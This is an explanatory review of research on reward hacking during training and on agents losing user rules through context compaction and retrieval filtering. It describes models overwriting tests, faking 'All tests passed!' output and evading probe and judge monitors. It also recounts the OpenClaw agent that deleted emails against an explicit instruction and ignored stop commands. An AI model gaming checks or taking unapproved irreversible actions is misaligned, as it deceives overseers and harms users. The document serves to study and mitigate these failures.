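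Screening by the true labels kept every labelled cheat out of training, yet cheating still took over in four of the ten seeds. The label covered only responses in which the model overwrote the tests and its solution was wrong. Training still included responses that overwrote the tests but solved the problem, and failed attempts at cheating, in which the solution didn't pass even the model's own tests. In a training run that the researchers show in detail, these two kinds came to make up most of the responses left after screening. Once the model routinely overwrites the tests, it is likely to cheat on every problem it can't solve, even though it has never trained on a labelled cheat.

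Perfect screening was still better than none, because it kept cheating from taking over in the other six seeds. It would probably have worked better with a broader label that covered every overwrite. Wong and colleagues similarly suggest screening with a monitor sensitive enough to catch attempts too, and accepting more false alarms.

### Why a penalty can fail too

When a probe or judge had to detect the cheating, most runs with the standard penalties still ended in cheating. One reason may be that the standard penalty of 3 points only cancels the reward for passing, as in the table column where the cheat scores 0. The model also learned to evade the monitors. Under the judge, the share of cheats with an explanation added after the code rose from 5% to 29%, and some cheats printed "All tests passed!". Under the probe, the model first found cheats that the probe had never recognised. Later,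 its internal numbers shifted so that the probe missed cheats it would once have caught.

Screening prevented this shift completely. The model can learn from penalties which of its runs the probe flags, but it learns almost nothing from discarded runs. This lack of information makes screening weak against cheating, but it also makes the monitor harder to evade. However, the model could still use cheats that the probe had missed from the start, and screening brought no benefit when the monitor was a judge.

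Doubling the weight of the penalty that rose with the probe's score also made 40% of runs collapse, with the model giving only wrong answers that the probe didn't flag. One such answer was a program that printed "Hello, world!".

Both the number and the pattern of a monitor's errors mattered. Simulated monitors that gave the wrong answer at random 10% or 30% of the time did at least as well as real monitors of similar or higher accuracy, because random errors leave the model nothing to exploit. Easier problems also helped, since the model could get more reward by solving them honestly. Without any monitor, cheating came to dominate in 60% of runs on an easier set of problems, compared with 100% on the standard set.

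Wong and colleagues recommend screening when the monitor is a probe, and they tested this on medical questions. Patients suggested a diagnosis, and the model earned half credit for agreeing with a wrong diagnosis. Combining a sensitive probe, screening and easier questions reduced this flattery by 22.4 percentage points, to about the level of a model trained without the loophole, and lowered accuracy by only 1.2 points. In a separate test at the same threshold, the probe caught 75% of the flattering answers but also flagged 48% of the others. In a third task, writing biographies without inventing facts, the best treatment with a probe reduced cheating by only 9 points, while a strong judge with a low threshold fully suppressed it.

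### Cleaning the examples before practice begins

Filtering out cheats worked much better in *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026), where the researchers did it before reinforcement learning. The model must solve a puzzle by combining given numbers to reach a target. It receives one file with the puzzle and another with the test, and can edit both. It can write a correct expression, or cheat by changing the target or making the test always return "true". Because the puzzles are simple arithmetic, the researchers could always check whether an answer was really correct.

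They first collected about 16,000 solutions from a stronger model, OpenAI's o4-mini, and kept the 15,599 that passed the test. About 1.2% of these, roughly 190, were cheats. Nobody had asked o4-mini to cheat, but it sometimes did when it couldn't find a solution. The researchers fine-tuned smaller models on this data, then trained them with reinforcement learning that rewarded passing the test.

Of eight models given reinforcement learning without the fine-tuning, only two learned to cheat. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct did not, but when it was first fine-tuned on the data with 1.2% cheats, it ended up cheating on 96% of puzzles. When the researchers removed the cheats from the fine-tuning data and repeated the same reinforcement learning, cheating stayed near zero. The model solved about 78% of the puzzles honestly, the best result of any treatment.

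Removing only some of the cheats may also help. In experiments with smaller models, Khalifa and colleagues varied the share of cheats in a fixed total of 2,000 examples. With 5% cheats, two of the three models levelled off at cheating rates of about 19% and 40%, compared with 45 to 52% when the share was 10 or 20%. The third reached about 80% at every share, but more slowly when there were fewer cheats.

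The two studies differ in what remained after filtering and in when the filtering happened. Since o4-mini tended to tamper with the files when it was stuck, removing the wrong answers that passed probably removed nearly all the tampering. In Wong's experiment, the model also overwrote tests on problems it could solve, and those runs remained. Khalifa and colleagues cleaned a fixed set of examples once, before their model had picked up the habit, while Wong and colleagues screened runs from a model that had already found the trick and kept using it in new runs.

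Cleaning the examples can only prevent cheating that the examples would have taught, so it would not help with the two models that learned to cheat without any examples. Models also cheat more readily in some environments than in others. Qwen3-4B cheated in all ten of Wong's untreated runs, but its cheating rate in *Countdown-Code* stayed below 20% even after fine-tuning on data that included cheats.

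Penalties also worked in *Countdown-Code*. They brought cheating below 20%, and the model kept improving at the puzzles. The penalised cheats still earned between 0.25 and 0.75 points, more than an honest failure, so a penalty doesn't have to make the score negative if the agent can earn more by solving the task. Easy detection helped, because every cheat required changing a file and a simple comparison of the files would reveal it. Khalifa and colleagues recommend cleaning the examples wherever someone can check them once in advance, and using penalties otherwise.

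### Learning to cheat from honest answers

A model can learn to cheat from examples that contain no cheating. In *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels*, Azarbal and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o-mini programming problems along with the test cases, one of which was wrong. To pass every test, the model had to write an exception for the wrong one, which the researchers counted as a cheat.

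They created the training data in three steps:

1. They told the model to pass the tests even if that required special exceptions. With this instruction, it cheated 28% of the time.
2. They sampled ten answers to each problem, selected honest ones, and removed any remaining cheats. This left 146 examples. A language model did the labelling, and a manual check found two or three cheats that it had missed.
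3. They deleted the instruction to cheat and fine-tuned the same model on the honest answers.

The trained model cheated significantly more often than the original on new problems of the same kind. When the researchers kept the instruction during training, the same honest answers made the model cheat less.

The likely cause is the reasoning the model wrote before each answer, which the filter didn't check. The model mentioned the test cases in half of the examples, said it intended to pass them in 32%, and noted that one was wrong in 20%. In one example, the task was to find the smallest of three numbers, and a test wrongly gave 20 as the smallest of 10, 20 and 0. The model considered adding an exception for that test, then wrote a correct program. Training on such examples with the instruction deleted teaches the model to think about getting around tests when nobody has asked it to.

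Azarbal and colleagues chose an honest answer for each problem where they could, but a reader of the post suggested that the filter might still have favoured problems where cheating is difficult, since a model can talk about cheating on those without doing it. Several readers asked for a version trained on the answers without the reasoning, which would test the explanation directly. The researchers agreed this would be valuable but had not done it.

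The experiment is also small and covers one kind of task. The researchers think this mechanism is almost certainly not why leading models cheat today. But a developer does something very similar when they use a special prompt to produce training data, filter the results and then remove the prompt.

### Traits hidden in unrelated data

Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a model can pass on a trait through data that has no visible connection with it, so a filter may have nothing to find. They call this subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers tell a teacher model that it loves cats and ask it to continue lists of random numbers. A filter discards every reply that contains anything except three-digit numbers and separators. A student model trained on the remaining replies sometimes starts naming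 cats as its favourite animal.

The effect generally depends on the teacher and student sharing a starting model. One proposed explanation is that making one word more likely in a model also makes certain unrelated words more likely, and these links probably differ between models. Azarbal and colleagues used this condition to test whether their own result was subliminal, by training other OpenAI models on GPT-4o-mini's honest answers. Cheating rose in GPT-4o and fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had cheated a lot to begin with. All three still cheated more than when the instruction stayed in the training prompt. The visible reasoning must therefore explain at least part of their result, although hidden signals may have added to it in GPT-4o-mini.

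The condition that teacher and student share a starting model matters for agents because an agent that trains on its own filtered runs always meets it. Using a teacher from another model family should reduce the risk of subliminal learning, but not the risk from visible reasoning.

Nief and colleagues found that subliminal learning is fragile. They studied mainly Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 3-4B, fine-tuned with LoRA, which trains a small add-on to the model instead of all its weights. The effect was strongest with a medium-sized add-on and disappeared when they trained all the weights. The best size depended on the preferred animal, a preference for dolphins never transferred, and another model, Llama 3.1, didn't show the effect. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, but OpenAI doesn't publish how its fine-tuning service works, so it is unclear whether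 the same limits apply there.

The effect also depends on the system prompt, the standing instructions placed before a conversation. In one experiment, the student trained under a prompt that called it ChatGPT. When tested with the same prompt, it mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers to questions such as what its favourite animal was. With Qwen's default prompt, it did so in 0.9%, less than the model's 8.9% before training. A developer who tested only with the default prompt would have concluded that training had removed the preference.

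Schrodi and colleagues stopped the transfer by excluding from training the individual tokens on which the teacher and student made different predictions. A filter can therefore work if it compares the two models' predictions, but inspecting the numbers alone would not identify those tokens.

### Keeping the cheats and asking for them

Inoculation prompting, which two research groups introduced in 2025, reverses what Azarbal and colleagues did. The trainer keeps the bad examples but adds an instruction that asks for or permits the behaviour, then removes the instruction when the model goes into use. The model is meant to learn to cheat when told to, rather than in general.

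The method is mainly meant to stop models that learn to cheat from behaving worse in other ways. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, trained Llama-3.3-70B on 103 programming problems with incorrect tests, after giving it hints about ways to cheat. Models that learned to cheat also behaved worse in unrelated situations, such as when they could use blackmail to stop a new monitoring system or frame a colleague for breaking financial rules. Other models, trained on the same problems with a prompt that called cheating acceptable, also learned to cheat, but they behaved about as well in these situations as models that had never learned to.

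This agrees with an earlier result by MacDiarmid and colleagues, who found inoculation the most reliable of the remedies they tried. However, Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit in the models they tested. Jose and Stastny used some of the same tests of misbehaviour as Golechha and colleagues, so the benefit may depend on the model and training environment, which differed between the two studies.

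The method has other drawbacks. The trainer has to know about the bad behaviour to ask for it, and complex traits require specific prompts. Permission to cheat can make the agent learn to cheat sooner. In *Countdown-Code*, inoculation nearly eliminated cheating once the instruction was removed, but the model solved fewer puzzles honestly than it did with penalties or cleaned examples. Anyone who can write the finished system's instructions can presumably bring the behaviour back by asking for it.

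Jose and Stastny tried to avoid adding a prompt to every later stage of training by first fine-tuning the model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that described cheating as a helpful way for developers to find flaws. The model came to approve of cheating when asked, but after it learned to cheat, it behaved worse than models given no documents. Its training runs ended between 0.37 and 0.55 on a combined misbehaviour score from 0 to 1, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the others. The documents did work when they linked cheating to something new, such as a particular ethical view, but they failed to break the existing link between cheating and bad character. For now, inoculation seems to need the prompt in the training itself.

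### How a trainer would notice

A rising score is no evidence that screening has worked, because cheating also raises the score. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) argues that no analysis of the training records can determine whether screening has worked if the automatic check is the only source of information about which answers are correct. The same records would fit several accounts of which high-scoring answers were correct. The trainer needs outside information, such as hidden tests or a sample of runs that a person has checked.

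The most useful measure is how often the agent attempts to cheat. In Wong's experiment, the number of cheats left after screening was zero by design, so it could not have revealed the problem. The share of all runs that overwrote the tests, whether or not the solution was correct, would have shown the problem growing. For Azarbal's data, the equivalent would be to count how often the reasoning mentions getting around the tests, as well as how often the answer does it.

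A second monitor is of limited help. In three of Wong's runs, the accuracy of the judge used in training fell by 43%, and the accuracy of three other judges, which the model had never trained against, fell by 30 to 34%. Removing the opportunity to cheat is a better check. Wong and colleagues renamed the test function during evaluation, so a model that had only learned to write run_tests() gained nothing by writing it.

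The trainer should also test the agent on tasks outside its training. After training on number puzzles, Khalifa's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was tested on HumanEval, a standard programming benchmark. Of its solutions that passed the tests it could see, 38% cheated, up from 3% before this training. It used a different trick, copying expected answers into its programs, so a search for the original trick would have found nothing. The strongest penalty during training reduced the share that cheated to 15%, still five times the original rate.

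## Shortening or filtering what a running agent sees

An agent can also lose information after training, while it is working. A language model's context window is the maximum number of tokens it can read at once. This window must hold the user's instructions, the agent's earlier actions and their results. *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (Cim, Topcu and colleagues, 2026) puts the windows of current leading models at 100,000 to 1 million tokens, or roughly 150 to 2,500 pages of dense text. But an agent can use several hundred thousand tokens in a single run on some recent benchmarks, as *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) reports.

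Another reason to shorten the history is that a long one slows every further step. Models also tend to overlook information in the middle of a long context, so removing old material can improve their work. Salle and colleagues cite a report by Anthropic that clearing out old tool results improved performance on an internal search test by 29%.

An agent that works with a large collection of documents also loses information through search, because it receives only the few documents that the search step picks out.

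### Compaction step by step

Context compaction, which swaps the earlier conversation for a summary, usually works like this:

1. After each turn, the harness (the software around the model) compares the length of the history with a threshold. Most harnesses set this at 90 to 95% of the context window.
2. When the history reaches the threshold, the harness adds a request to summarise the work so far. The agent's own model usually writes the summary, though some developers use a cheaper model. The agent has to wait, often for tens of seconds.
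3. The harness starts a new context that contains the system prompt, the summary and an instruction to continue. Some harnesses also keep the last few turns or the current files word for word.
4. The agent carries on from the summary. When the context fills up again, the model summarises the first summary along with everything since.

A summary grows much more slowly than the history it replaces. Cim and colleagues tested four models of 8 to 120 billion parameters, which summarized a history of about 2,000 tokens in about 1,000. When the history was 48 times longer, the summary was only about three times longer, or 3% of the history's length. Asking for a "very detailed" summary instead of a concise one made little difference.

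Each model also summarised the same history ten times. For a 96,000-token history, the standard deviation of the summary's length was 43% to 172% of the average, depending on the model. The content varied more than it did for short histories, so whether a summary keeps a particular instruction depends partly on chance.

### Why a prohibition is easily lost

A summary written so that an agent can continue a task will mostly cover what the agent has done and what it should do next. An instruction such as "don't delete anything until I approve" describes neither. If the summary omits it, the task still makes sense and is even simpler.

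A missing fact is easier for an agent to notice and replace than a missing rule. An agent that no longer has the name of a file will have to look for it, and will probably find it on the disk. But nothing prompts an agent to look for a rule it has no record of, and the only copy may have been in the deleted conversation.

A summary that leaves out the rule can also give the agent a false belief about what the user wants, by restating the task without its condition. In one experiment, the user had asked only for suggestions about which emails to delete, but the summary described the task as deleting promotional and spam emails.

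### The OpenClaw incident

That experiment re-created an incident from February 2026. Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, was using OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can manage email and calendars. Willison (2026) reproduces her posts about the incident. She had asked the agent to check an inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to".

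The same arrangement had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, but on her much larger real inbox the agent started removing emails without asking. Screenshots show it planning to trash everything older than 15 February that was not on its list of emails to keep. Yue told it three times in three minutes to stop, but it carried on. She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer hosting it and shut down its processes.

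Reports differ on how much the agent removed. *Meta head Summer Yue loses 200+ emails to rogue OpenClaw agent* (Çıtak, 2026) puts the number at over 200 emails. The Indian Express' *When AI agents misfire* says in one place that the agent deleted all her emails and in another that it trashed and archived hundreds. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) says only that the agent attempted to delete them. Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails* quotes a later message in which the agent said it had "bulk-trashed and archived hundreds". The agent didn't specify there how many it trashed and how many it only archived.

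Yue blamed compaction, writing that the real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, during which the agent lost her original instruction. This is plausible, but when she later asked the agent whether it remembered the rule, it replied that it did and had broken it. That reply is weak evidence against her account, because her question had just restated the rule and a model may simply agree.

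Another possible cause is a leftover instruction to "be proactive". Yue had deleted all the ones she could find in the agent's files but thought she might have missed one, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. Compaction also doesn't obviously explain why the agent ignored her commands to stop, since those were new messages. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* mentions that, according to readers, OpenClaw has a built-in response to a plain "stop", but her messages all used other wording.

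### Re-creating the incident

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, asked an agent based on the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b to review an inbox and suggest deletions, but not to act until told to. The harness compacted the history when it passed 100,000 tokens. The researchers then sent a message such as "continue", which didn't authorise any deletions.

The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of the 100 sessions, but it deleted emails afterwards in 30 of them. The summary kept the rule in only 25 sessions. The agent deleted emails in 2 of those 25 (8%) and in 28 of the 75 where the rule was gone (37%). The sessions combined 20 random seeds with five versions of the follow-up message, so they may not be fully independent, and the percentages are less certain than they look.

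The agent still deleted emails in 13 sessions when the user repeated the rule in the first message after compaction, probably because the summary described deletion as the task and the agent had to weigh the reminder against it. Restoring a sentence lost in compaction therefore doesn't always fully repair the damage.

### How often rules survive

Wang and colleagues then measured the loss more broadly. For each of three kinds of work (chatting, using tools and researching on the web), they assembled 50 histories of about 100,000 tokens each. They added each of 15 instructions to the first user message of every history, which gave 750 cases for each kind of work. A language model judged whether each summary still contained the instruction.

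The tested methods kept 17% of the instructions on average, but the methods differed greatly. One kept only the last five turns, so it was bound to lose an instruction from the first turn. GPT-5.4-mini, the only commercial model in the comparison, kept 98% of the instructions in its best case and 6.7% in its worst.

The researchers also used 126 constraints that people wrote in real requests for software changes, along with the coding sessions that followed. No method kept more than 28.6% of these constraints. This is better evidence than the results for the added instructions, which were inserted into unrelated conversations.

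An instruction's wording made some difference to whether it survived. Calling it important raised its survival rate from 9.1% to 22.0% for one version of gpt-oss-120b on tool-use sessions. Repeating an instruction also helped, but the benefit levelled off after about 30 repetitions. Most summaries were more likely to keep an instruction near the end of the history.

Instructions survived compaction much better in short histories, with retention reaching about 90% after 10,000 tokens of tool use. Compacting early might still gain nothing over a long run, because an agent that compacts every 10,000 tokens will do so about ten times over 100,000 tokens. If each summary independently keeps an instruction 90% of the time, the chance that it survives all ten is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. In tests by Wang and colleagues, the best open-weight setup kept 36% of such instructions after a single compaction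 at 100,000 tokens. They didn't measure this trade-off, and survival rates could differ when the model is summarising an earlier summary.

### Testing the same rule present, missing and pinned

The inbox experiment can't fully separate the loss of a rule from the other effects of a long session. *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) compared the same request under four conditions. Each of nine tasks had a rule, such as never emailing anyone outside the company, and ended with a request that would break it. In the first condition, the agent never received the rule. In the second, the full history contained it. In the third, the harness compacted that history. In the fourth, the harness also pinned the rule by storing it separately and copying it back into the context after compaction.

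Chen tested seven models, with three attempts at each task. A program checked whether the agent's final action broke the rule, so the main result didn't depend on another model's judgement. The table shows how often agents broke the rule, for all seven models together and for two that behaved very differently.

| Condition | All seven models | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | GLM-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule absent | 47% | 37% | 44% |
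| Rule present in the full history | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| History compacted | 30% | 59% | 0% |
| History compacted, rule pinned | 0% | 0% | 0% |

DeepSeek broke the rule more often after compaction than when it had never received the rule (16 attempts against 10, out of 27 each). Chen suggests that the summary made the forbidden action look like a normal part of the task, but chance could also explain a difference this small.

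GLM's good result came from its summaries. When GLM continued from a summary that DeepSeek had written, it broke the rule in 53% of attempts at the five tasks with company-specific rules. When DeepSeek continued from GLM's summaries, it broke the rule in 13% of attempts, compared with 93% when it used its own summaries. A developer who switches to a cheaper model for summaries can therefore make an agent less safe without changing the model that acts.

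A further test on GLM supports the explanation that the missing rule was the cause. GLM broke the rule 60% of the time when the summary omitted it, and never when the rule was put back into the same summary. GLM also never broke the rule when given a long, uncompacted history, though at 5,900 tokens this was far shorter than the histories in Wang's study.

Compaction raised the violation rate by 50 percentage points for company-specific rules, such as a spending limit or a ban on emails in other languages, but by only 6 points for rules against obviously dangerous actions, such as deleting a live database. Because of their training, models often refuse to take such actions even without a rule. An organisation that checks only for these actions could fail to notice that compaction has removed its own policies.

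These experiments used deliberately short summaries, so 30% isn't an estimate of how often agents break rules in ordinary use. When Chen reduced the allowed length from 300 words to 15, the share of summaries that kept the rule fell from 88% to 23%, and violations rose from 7% to 28%. In long sessions, a developer who asks for a longer summary may not get one, given Cim and colleagues' findings on length instructions.

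### Why benchmark scores hardly change

Salle and colleagues tested newer commercial models on long tasks in which the agent produced its own history. The tasks came from PaperBench (reproducing machine learning papers), ProgramBench (rebuilding a program without its source code) and PostTrainBench (training a small language model). The researchers varied the compaction threshold from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. At the lowest threshold, the two GPT models compacted their histories 15 to 28 times per run on average.

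The compaction threshold made no measurable difference to the scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model, did worse on PaperBench when it compacted more often, scoring 0.38 at the lowest threshold and about 0.60 at 260,000 tokens and above. The researchers ran each setup only twice per task, on a few tasks from each benchmark, so they could have missed small differences for the other two models.

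ProgramBench has three rules against cheating: agents must not copy the original program, use the internet, or submit work derived from the original. On average, the summary was missing 0.92 of these rules after the first compaction, 1.93 after the tenth, and 2.65 after the thirtieth. The researchers had asked for the summaries to include constraints "that should persist".

GPT-5.3-Codex dropped an average of 2.73 rules per summary, GPT-5.4 dropped 1.76 and Claude Opus 4.6 dropped 0.51. This difference may explain part of the increase over time. Runs that never reach a tenth compaction don't count towards the later averages, so models that compact often influence those averages more. Still, a later summary can't easily restore a rule that an earlier one omitted, so losses should also accumulate within a run.

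An ordinary benchmark can miss all this because it scores only the finished product. The goal stays the same throughout, and the agent's files remain on disk, so it can reread them after compaction and continue. A program built by copying the original can pass the same tests as one built within the rules. The score would show the loss only if a separate check counted broken rules.

The study doesn't show that losing the rules caused cheating, because the agents that cheated started before the first compaction. Cheating could even have caused the loss, since an agent that is already breaking a rule may be less likely to include it in a summary.

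Salle and colleagues also looked at 44 real coding sessions between users and agents. The first summary after each instruction kept about 81% of the 269 constraints that users had given, far more than the 28.6% in Wang's study. A small part of the gap arises because the 269 included requirements for the product itself, which summaries rarely lost. The published percentages imply that about 74% of the other constraints survived. The sessions also came from a different harness and different models, and an agent that talks with its user throughout may receive more reminders than one working from a single request.

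The losses followed a similar pattern to those in the other studies. Summaries lost 6.2% of the requirements about what to build, 35.9% of the instructions about how to work, and 36.8% of the instructions about what to leave alone.

### When a search leaves out the correction

A retrieval filter selects which documents an agent receives from a larger collection, typically by scoring each one for how well it matches the question and passing on the top few. Retrieval can give an agent knowledge that its training data lacked, as it did for EleutherAI's filtered models when they received the relevant abstracts. But the scores measure relevance rather than truth, so the agent may receive documents that contain false claims.

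Suppose a clinic has ten documents about the maximum dose of a drug. Nine give an old limit, and one explains that the limit has been halved. If the search returns only the top five documents and ranks the new one seventh, the agent receives five sources that all agree on the wrong dose. The agent could mistake this agreement for strong evidence, when the search produced it by leaving out the correction. A filter that removes documents conflicting with the majority would discard the correction every time.

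Passing on only the outdated documents gives the agent a false belief. Leaving out all ten would probably do less harm, because the agent would then have a reason to search again or say it didn't know.

Removing conflicting information can also be the right choice. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, describe research on agents that store facts in memory. When facts changed, agents whose memory only added entries performed worse than agents with no memory. Cancelling the entries that newer facts contradicted kept the agents accurate. This worked because it removed the older of two conflicting entries, whereas a filter that keeps what most entries agree on would often remove the newer one.

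Some questions can't be answered from a small selection of the text. Salle and colleagues cite a test of an agent built on GPT-5 that compacted its input. It scored 70.5 on a benchmark of hard web searches, but only 0.1 on one where the answer depended on nearly every line of the text. The agent lost information by summarising, but a search that passed on only a few passages would have the same problem.

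An agent can also receive the right claim without its conditions. For example, a stored note might say that a customer gets a discount but omit that this was an unverified request. Shah and Kathrotia report that merging stored notes caused this kind of error in 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model. Storing each note with a label for its source's level of authority eliminated the resulting unauthorised actions. The equivalent for documents would be to give the agent each one's date and source, and the number of other documents the search found but left out.

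### Pinning the rules

Pinning is the most thoroughly tested way to protect an agent's rules from compaction. In Chen's experiment, it added only about 47 tokens to the context. But the harness has to identify what to pin, and users don't usually label their instructions as rules.

Wang and colleagues had a small language model read each user message and add any constraints to a separate list, which the harness then attached to the summary. To measure the effect, they gave another model a choice between two actions, one of which broke a constraint. They averaged the results over several summarising methods.

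| Kind of session | Instructions kept in summary | Instructions kept in separate list | Obeyed with summary only | Obeyed with summary and list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 1.1% | 90.3% | 53.9% | 93.4% |
| Tool use | 11.6% | 93.7% | 54.4% | 96.2% |
| Web research | 5.4% | 95.1% | 53.7% | 96.3% |

With only a summary, the model did little better than the 50% expected from guessing. With the list, it did almost as well as when the researchers put the instruction directly into the context. Asking the summarising model to pay attention to constraints was much less effective, and in chat sessions the summarising model kept fewer than 40% of them.

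These results come from the three sets of constructed sessions, not the coding sessions with naturally written constraints. A real constraint may be harder to recognise than a sentence that someone added to a message. Rules can also change, so the list has to record when the user withdraws or replaces one.

Chen acknowledges that pinning still fails in some tests. One possible reason is that pinning keeps the rule in the context but doesn't make the agent follow it. In the inbox experiment, the agent sometimes deleted emails even when the summary contained the rule.

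A rule stored in a file survives compaction only if the harness reloads the file afterward. Tom's Hardware notes that rules in OpenClaw's memory file effectively survive. In Chen's tests, compaction didn't affect rules in the system prompt, which the harness preserved. But compaction raised violations by 45 percentage points when the rule was a memory entry in the ordinary history, almost as much as when it was a user instruction.

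### Placeholders and full logs

Developers can shorten the history without rewriting the user's messages by having the harness replace each old tool result, such as a long web page, with a short note. The record still shows which tool the agent used and what it asked for. Lindenbauer and colleagues found in 2025 that agents solved as many software problems with this method as with summarising, at lower cost.

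Shah and Kathrotia take that result as a sign that rewriting, not shortening, makes rules disappear. This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it. As Salle and colleagues point out, both methods compared kept the original request in the context, so neither could lose the rules in that request.

Placeholders are most useful when tool results take up most of the context. In a very long session, the user's messages and the agent's writing will eventually fill it too. The version Salle and colleagues tested therefore also used ordinary summaries, which could still omit a rule.

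Another option is to save the whole history to a file before each compaction and tell the agent where the file is, so that it can look up anything compaction removes. This didn't improve scores on any of the three benchmarks, and GPT-5.3-Codex's average on PaperBench fell from 0.38 to about 0.24. A log helps if the agent realises that a detail is missing and looks it up, but an agent that has lost a rule has no reason to look for it.

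The log is more useful to people investigating an incident. If OpenClaw's harness had saved each summary alongside the history it replaced, anyone with access could have checked whether Yue's instruction survived. Shah and Kathrotia recommend recording which rules each compaction kept, and blocking or repairing any summary that has lost one. This check needs a model to recognise reworded rules, so it can make mistakes too.

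### Making the tool require approval

For actions that are hard to undo, the safest approach is to enforce the rule outside the model. A mail tool could work like this:

1. The agent submits a list of emails that it proposes to delete.
2. The user approves some or all of them, and the harness records the decision where the agent can't change it.
3. The tool checks every deletion against that record and refuses any that the user hasn't approved.
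4. The harness marks each approval as used, so that the agent can't apply it to another batch.

Compaction can't remove this protection, because it doesn't depend on what the agent has in its context. If the agent loses the rule, it may try to delete something, but the tool will block the deletion. For a job like Yue's, it would be simpler to give the agent read-only access to the mail. It could still suggest which emails to delete, and she could delete them herself.

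Many agents don't have such checks. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study of the rule files developers write for agents, in which 84 to 96% of the security rules had no matching control in the harness. Those rules work only while the model has them in its context and follows them.

The check also has to cover every way the agent can take the action. Yue's agent handled her mail by running commands on her computer. An agent with a general command line and the mailbox password can bypass a delete button that has the check built in. The developer would have to put the check in the mail service itself or withhold the password.

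Many rules are also too vague for a tool to enforce. A program can check whether an email is going outside the company, but it can't easily check whether code is original or a report is fair to both sides. Rules like these still need to be pinned, and someone needs to check the work.

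## Testing a filtered system before and after release

Many of the best tests of a filtered system need material that exists only before the filter runs, so testing starts with keeping records. A developer who plans ahead can collect this material easily, but an auditor who arrives later may find only the kept data and the finished system.

### Recording the filter and what it removed

The record should give the filter's purpose, its exact rule (the word list, or the version of the classifier), its threshold, and how many items of each kind went in and came out. Readers need the purpose to judge whether a removal was a mistake. Removing an ordinary beach photograph is clearly a mistake if the purpose is "remove sexual images", but nobody can tell whether it is one if the purpose is only "improve the data".

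Counting pages before and after a filter gives its keep rate. When several filters run in sequence, each needs its own counts, because the rates multiply. If three filters each keep 80% of the pages they receive in a dialect, only 51% remain at the end, although no single filter looks severe.

The developer should also store the removed items, or a random sample of them. A random sample of 300 is enough to estimate the share of wrongly removed items to within about 6 percentage points. Sampling only the items with the most extreme scores would make the filter look too good, because those are the clearest cases, while sampling only items near the threshold would make it look too bad. It's also worth setting aside a second random sample before any filter runs, to use as test data later.

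Developers must permanently delete some removed material. Keeping child sexual abuse images is a crime, for example, so a developer can record only how many the filter removed and why. Developers can keep weapons-related text in storage that few people can open. For an agent that shortens its own history, the equivalent record pairs each summary with the history it replaced.

### Asking reviewers about two kinds of harm

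People should then read the sample mixed with items that the filter kept, without knowing which are which, so that the filter's decisions can't influence theirs. Reading the kept items also shows them what the filter missed.

Reviewers should separately estimate how much harm keeping each item would do and how much harm removing it would do. If they only say whether to remove the item, each reviewer weighs the two harms privately, and disagreements are hard to interpret. Separate estimates also help in choosing how to treat each item.

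| | Removing it does little harm | Removing it does serious harm |
|---|---|---|
| **Keeping it does little harm** | Remove it if that saves money | Keep it |
| **Keeping it does serious harm** | Remove it | Rewrite it, add context, or restrict access |

A page on handling a dangerous virus safely might belong in the bottom right cell. A reviewer who could only keep or remove the page would have to ignore one of the harms.

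Some reviewers should come from the groups whose text or images the filter may remove too often. These reviewers are more likely to recognise a reclaimed slur or a dialect phrase, and to know what a group loses when the filter removes such text. But a few people can't speak for a whole group, so each item needs more than one reviewer. For technical subjects, the affected group may be a profession, such as virologists or nurses.

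### What small paired models can predict

Reviewers can judge whether an item deserved removal, but not how removing it affected the model. That effect is hard to guess. In *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues, 2025), training on the pages that a quality classifier selected could work better than training on the classifier's own reference set of good text, even when that set was large enough to train on.

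Paired models can measure that, but results from a small pair may not hold for larger models. *DataDecide* (2025) tested this by training models of several sizes, with three random seeds, on each of 25 corpora that differed in their sources, filtering and removal of duplicates. When the corpora were compared two at a time, the one that produced the better model at 150 million parameters also did so at 1 billion in about 80% of comparisons. Guessing would be right half the time.

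A developer who relied on this method would still choose the worse corpus about one time in five. The larger models were also less than seven times the size of the smaller ones, and the difference in size between small models and commercial ones is far greater. Filtered and unfiltered versions of the same corpus may be especially hard to rank because they share so much text.

Counting correct answers can miss improvements in a small model, which might raise the probability it gives to a correct answer from 5% to 15% and still get the question wrong. When *DataDecide* used probabilities instead, it could predict the better corpus more than 80% of the time on several standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and programming, using 0.01% of the computing needed for the larger models.

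Nait Saada and colleagues also report that small experiments can reliably estimate data quality, as they define it. But the best threshold for a quality filter changes with scale. Reflection AI found that its larger test models did best with more tiers of text. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) compared keeping the top 3%, 10%, 30% and 100% of a corpus. Keeping only 3% worked best when little computing power was used for training, but lighter filters did better than it as computing power increased. The pattern was similar in a second corpus.

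*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) suggests that with enough computing, it is best not to filter at all. The researchers shrank Common Crawl, a huge public collection of web pages, and its filtered versions by the same proportion so that they could train with much more computing relative to the amount of data. The result held as they made the experiments a hundred times larger, provided the models were big enough.

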